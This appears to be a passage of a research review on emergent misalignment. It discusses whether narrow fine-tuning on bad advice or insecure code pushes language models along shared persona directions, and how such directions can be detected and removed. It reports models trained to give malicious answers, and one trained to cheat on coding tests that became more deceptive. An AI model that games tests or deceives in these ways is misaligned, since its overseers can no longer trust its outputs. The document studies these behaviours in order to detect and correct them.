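There is good evidence that persona directions exist before narrow fine-tuning. OpenAI's features came from the base model, and steering with them could make the original chat model misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt found that their persona direction could also distinguish misaligned from aligned answers in a Qwen base model. As with refusal, later training seems to use something pre-training had already produced.

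But researchers identified most of these directions using the behaviour they wanted to explain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew about the misbehaviour and had prompts that reliably produced it. Drake and Eberstadt needed misaligned answers to compute their direction, so they first had to train a misaligned model.

To test whether they could have found the features with less prior knowledge, Wang and colleagues repeated the first comparison using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts designed to bring out misaligned answers. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features still ranked among the 100 features that had increased most. But the researchers would also have had to check the others on that list, and they did not test whether they could have identified the important ones without knowing what misbehaviour to look for.

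Once identified, the toxic persona feature could serve as an early warning of misalignment. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. For insecure code, that score rose above zero only when 75% of the examples were bad. The feature also became more active in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive. Increased activity can therefore signal a problem, but it doesn't show how widely or in what way the model will misbehave.

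Nadaf came closest to finding the directions in advance. He ran the same answers through an unmodified chat model after instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and defined a subspace from the differences in activations. He fixed this subspace before training any misaligned model with it. When he added it to the unmodified model, up to 45.4% of answers were misaligned.

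Zou and colleagues had contrasted honest and dishonest speakers in a similar way in 2023, so researchers could have tried Nadaf's method before anyone discovered emergent misalignment. But Nadaf chose to compare reckless with careful speakers after that discovery, when researchers already had a reason to look for a persona that narrow training might strengthen.

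## Whether different narrow tasks push models along the same direction

Bad medical advice, risky financial advice and insecure code have little in common as subjects. If fine-tuning on each strengthens the same disposition, it should shift a model's activations in much the same direction. Researchers could then find that direction in one misaligned model and use it to detect or correct misalignment in others. If the direction depends on the training data, they would need a new one for each dataset.

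### The evidence for convergence

In 2025 Anna Soligo and colleagues concluded that misaligned models converge on a shared direction. They calculated a difference in means from a misaligned model's activations and used it to cause or reduce misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, their directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, and removing a direction found in one model also worked in others. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, reports that a direction from one fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 model could remove misalignment from others with different training configurations.

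A cosine of 0.8 is very high for vectors with thousands of entries, but each vector still has a component perpendicular to the other that is 60% of its full length.

Nadaf found similar agreement in three 14-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and bad advice about extreme sports. The shifts in their activations scored 0.90 on an index of shared direction, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. Financial training also made misaligned answers to medical questions more likely relative to aligned ones, and medical training had a similar but much smaller effect on financial questions.

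These three datasets cover different subjects, but in each one a user asks for advice and the assistant confidently gives bad advice. The agreement between them could therefore come from this shared format as well as from the harmfulness of the advice.

### Different results for insecure code

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tests whether the convergence extends to data in other formats, using 32-billion-parameter models from the Olmo 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. One dataset expresses unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These preferences are harmless, but earlier work had found that training on them can cause misalignment. The researchers also rewrote the medical and aesthetic datasets as code. In one aesthetic example, the assistant writes a function that returns the sentence about recorder solos.

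The table gives the cosine similarity between directions from models trained on different datasets.

| Model | Training datasets compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
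| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The direction from medical advice was closer to the one from harmless aesthetic preferences than to the one from the same medical advice written as code. In this comparison, format affected the direction more than whether the content was harmful.

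The format of the training data also affected how misaligned the models became. The researchers changed only this format, for example by rewriting the insecure code dataset as advice, and kept the test questions the same. Data in advice format caused more misalignment than data in code format, and changing the format cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

The low cosines might partly reflect writing style. Syed trained four small models on insecure code and gave them 115 prompts unrelated to coding. Between 37% and 66% of their answers contained code or referred to insecure programming, compared with 3% before training. If a model's misaligned answers contain more code than its aligned ones, the difference in means will partly reflect the extra code. The resulting direction would then differ from one taken from a model that answers only in prose, even if both models had become equally malicious.

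*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* also tested removing directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction at layer 32 lowered the rate to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction at the same layer raised it to 15.28%. If the two models shared an axis, both removals should have reduced misalignment.

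This is a clear failure of transfer, but the reason for the increase is uncertain. The component along the insecure-code direction may have been reducing misalignment in the medical model, or it may have been negative. If the component was −4 for aligned answers and −1 for misaligned ones, setting both to zero would push the activations past the misaligned group. The direction would then have similar effects in the two models, which is closer to what we would expect from a shared axis. The result also comes from one model and one pair of datasets, without a random direction for comparison.

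### Distance from the training data

The paper's own explanation is that misalignment spreads most to prompts that the original model represents in a similar way to the training data. For each of 822 prompts from real users, the researchers calculated

distance = 1 − cos(x, μ)

where x is the original model's activation at the end of the prompt and μ is the average activation for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model rate how evil its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, which means closer prompts received more evil answers. The correlation was only −0.07 for the original models.

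Distance predicts the answer to a single prompt less well than the correlation of −0.73 suggests, because the researchers sorted the prompts into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which removes much of the noise. For the three advice datasets, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which gave the model more room to misbehave. This was not true of insecure code, so open-endedness does not explain the pattern there.

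A study of a narrower effect gives causal evidence for a similar mechanism. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on advice that was right in its context, such as keeping research data so that others can reproduce the results. The models then gave similar advice where it was wrong, such as keeping an app's private user data. In a further experiment, the researchers subtracted the test questions' average activation from the training prompts' activations during fine-tuning, which made the two sets less alike. This substantially reduced misalignment in most cases, although the models fitted the training answers somewhat less well.

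None of this rules out a shared direction. In a rank-one adapter, the distance between prompts affects the size of the shift, a·x, but not its direction, b, so every dataset could produce the same b and still affect nearby prompts most. The evidence against a shared direction therefore comes from the cosines and the removal test.

The same problem weakens the paper's argument against the persona explanation. In four models trained on insecure code, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged about −0.75. When the researchers instead instructed the original models to be evil, the correlation averaged −0.08 and ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a wholesale switch to an evil persona. But an instruction is in every prompt, while the effect of a weight update depends on the prompt, so the two could produce different patterns even if they moved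 activations along the same direction.

### Shared attention heads

Models could also share the components that produce a direction. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, examined three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on bad medical, financial and extreme sports advice. For each model, they followed four steps:

1. Average the activations for misaligned and aligned answers to the same 50 prompts, and subtract to get a direction.
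2. Run the original model on a prompt, but replace one attention head's output with that of the fine-tuned model.
3. Measure how much this increases the cosine similarity between the activation at layer 23 and the direction.
4. Repeat for all 368 heads in earlier layers, and rank them.

Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were unrelated and every head were equally likely to rank highly, the expected number of such heads would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001. Some heads may be more likely to rank highly in any model, but that is unlikely to explain so much agreement.

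As each model wrote answers, the researchers then replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those from the original model. For comparison, they did the same with random heads from the same layers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, based on nine prompts with 16 answers each.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
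| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Copying their outputs from one fine-tuned model into another restored, on average, 59% to 119% of the effect of the second model's own heads. The researchers measured this effect as the model's preference for misaligned over aligned versions of fixed answers, so the result may not fully apply to text the model writes itself.

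Haseeb and Tahir warn that their directions may include differences in content or style, so they use the directions only to find heads, not to measure misalignment. The medical model also wrote all the answers they used to calculate the three directions, which could make the directions and the head rankings look more alike. This problem affects the replacement results less, because they are based on what the models write.

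This is good evidence that similar advice datasets affect some of the same components. But the experiment did not include insecure code, the dataset for which the directions diverged.

### A separate group for profanity

A 2025 draft by Hunter, posted on the forum LessWrong and not peer reviewed, found less agreement, even between steering vectors from models trained on different kinds of bad advice. It compares vectors from six misaligned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One research group trained three of them, on bad medical, financial and extreme sports advice, and someone else independently trained a second medical version. Hunter trained the other two, one on malicious answers and one on profane but otherwise helpful answers.

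The vectors formed three groups, with cosine similarities of 0.853 between the two medical vectors, 0.746 between the financial and sports vectors, and 0.412 between the profanity and malicious vectors. Across groups, the medical vector had a cosine similarity of −0.235 with the profanity vector and −0.081 with the malicious vector. Projecting vectors from the medical group onto the space of the profanity and malicious vectors kept 0.236 of their length. Squaring this gives the draft's figure of 5.6% shared variance.

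A cosine of −0.235 is well beyond the chance level of about 0.016 and indicates that the groups are somewhat opposed, so making the model more profane would lower its reading along the medical direction. Hunter nevertheless concludes that the groups are independent mechanisms.

The separation between medical and financial advice also conflicts with the results for Olmo and Qwen. Hunter took each vector from the layer where it worked best, and comparing vectors from different layers could lower their cosine similarities. The draft is also inconsistent. An early passage describes a dominant shared component, but the conclusion rejects a shared core.

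Hunter's steering vectors were 57% to 64% effective on the other group's models, but that group's vectors were only 12% to 15% effective on Hunter's. The two groups used different training procedures as well as different data, so the asymmetry can't be attributed to profanity. Hunter suggests the asymmetry might be because his training prompts covered a wide range of topics.

Bakman and colleagues also found nearly perpendicular directions in models trained on three kinds of acceptable advice. They calculated the directions in the same way as Soligo and colleagues, so this method does not automatically produce high cosines. The result is weaker evidence about emergent misalignment, because the models gave misaligned answers to at most 2% of the standard open-ended questions and each direction came from a different set of test questions.

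### Why the tests can disagree

Cosine similarity compares two directions, but the effects of steering with a direction or removing it also depend on the model being changed. If g is the gradient of misalignment with respect to that model's activations, adding a small amount ε of a direction v changes misalignment by about ε(g·v).

Steering can therefore transfer even between directions at right angles, as with refusal, because g can have a component along both.

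Transfer can also be stronger one way than the other. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, but g can differ between the two models. A model that is already badly misaligned also has less room to get worse.

Removal can fail to transfer even when the cosine is high. Take the directions

a = (0.9, 0.44, 0) and b = (0.9, 0, 0.44)

Suppose the first entry represents a conversational style, and the second and third affect misalignment. The cosine similarity between a and b is 0.81, mostly because they share the style. Removing a from an activation equal to b leaves about (0.17, −0.36, 0.44). The third entry is unchanged, so a model whose misalignment depends on that entry would be as misaligned as before.

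An intervention can also succeed for reasons unrelated to a shared direction. Syed calculated directions in models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, and converted each one for use in the other models with a fitted linear map. Subtracting the converted directions substantially reduced unwanted code in six of 12 combinations, by 13 to 46 answers out of 115. But random or perpendicular directions of the same length had comparable effects, so the reductions don't show that the model families share a direction.

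Syed's directions were more specific within a single model. Subtracting a model's own direction removed unwanted code from between 21 and 51 answers, depending on the model, and the control directions did much less in three of the four models. But adding the direction to the original model raised the number of such answers only from 4 to 14 in Qwen and not at all in the others. The direction may be necessary for the behaviour but not enough to cause it. These tests measured stray code rather than malicious intent, so they are weaker evidence about misalignment in general.

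A high cosine is evidence that misaligned answers differ from aligned ones in similar ways in two models, but the similarity may be stylistic. Successful steering shows that a direction can affect the receiving model, but not that training moved the model along it. Successful removal is better evidence that the receiving model relies on the direction, provided removing random directions has much less effect.

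### One axis, several axes or a different direction for each dataset

If all misaligned models moved along one axis, they would differ mainly in how far they had moved, so models with the same overall rate of misalignment should misbehave in similar ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tested this by training eight models on each of 13 datasets and measuring eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy.

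The rate of misaligned answers to the eight questions from Betley and colleagues accounted for about 60% of the variation in these behaviours. Yet models with identical rates often behaved differently. In a typical pair, the largest difference in any behaviour was 0.28 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase, compared with 0.07 from sampling noise. Models trained on insecure code had an average rate of zero on the eight questions but became more discriminatory. Some of the variation that the rate does not account for may come from differences between the eight models, not from the training data.

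Sharing a task also seems to matter more than sharing a topic. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that models trained on misaligned tutoring misbehaved more on tutoring prompts across subjects than models trained on misaligned critiques. This fits the finding that advice datasets on different subjects produce similar directions, while changing the format produces a different one.

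But insecure code and bad advice partly overlap. Nadaf compared reckless and careful speakers in an unmodified model, using text about code and three other subjects. The subspaces for any two subjects overlapped by about 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. A common persona core captured 89% of the code subspace. The model therefore represents reckless programmers and reckless advisers in partly the same way before any narrow training. Style contrasts overlapped even more across subjects, at 0.80, but about 82% of the persona core lay outside the style core.

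Fine-tuning on code may rely less on this common core than fine-tuning on advice does. Nadaf found that mixing bad financial and sports advice made misaligned answers more likely than merging two separately trained adapters did. Two pairs that included code showed no such gain. But a model trained on code and financial advice gave misaligned answers 41% of the time, compared with an average of 15% for models trained on a single subject, so the evidence is mixed.

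A few partly shared directions best explain the results, with the training data determining how far a model moves along each. A single direction describes the three advice datasets well in several models, but it does not explain why their directions have near-zero cosine similarity with the one from insecure code, unless differences in style are the main cause. Completely separate directions for each dataset would not explain why training on advice about different subjects, or even on harmless aesthetic preferences, produced such similar directions.

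A better test would train one model on each dataset in both advice and code format, then calculate every direction from the same answers, written by a model outside the comparison. If the directions still differed, the style of the answers could not be the cause.
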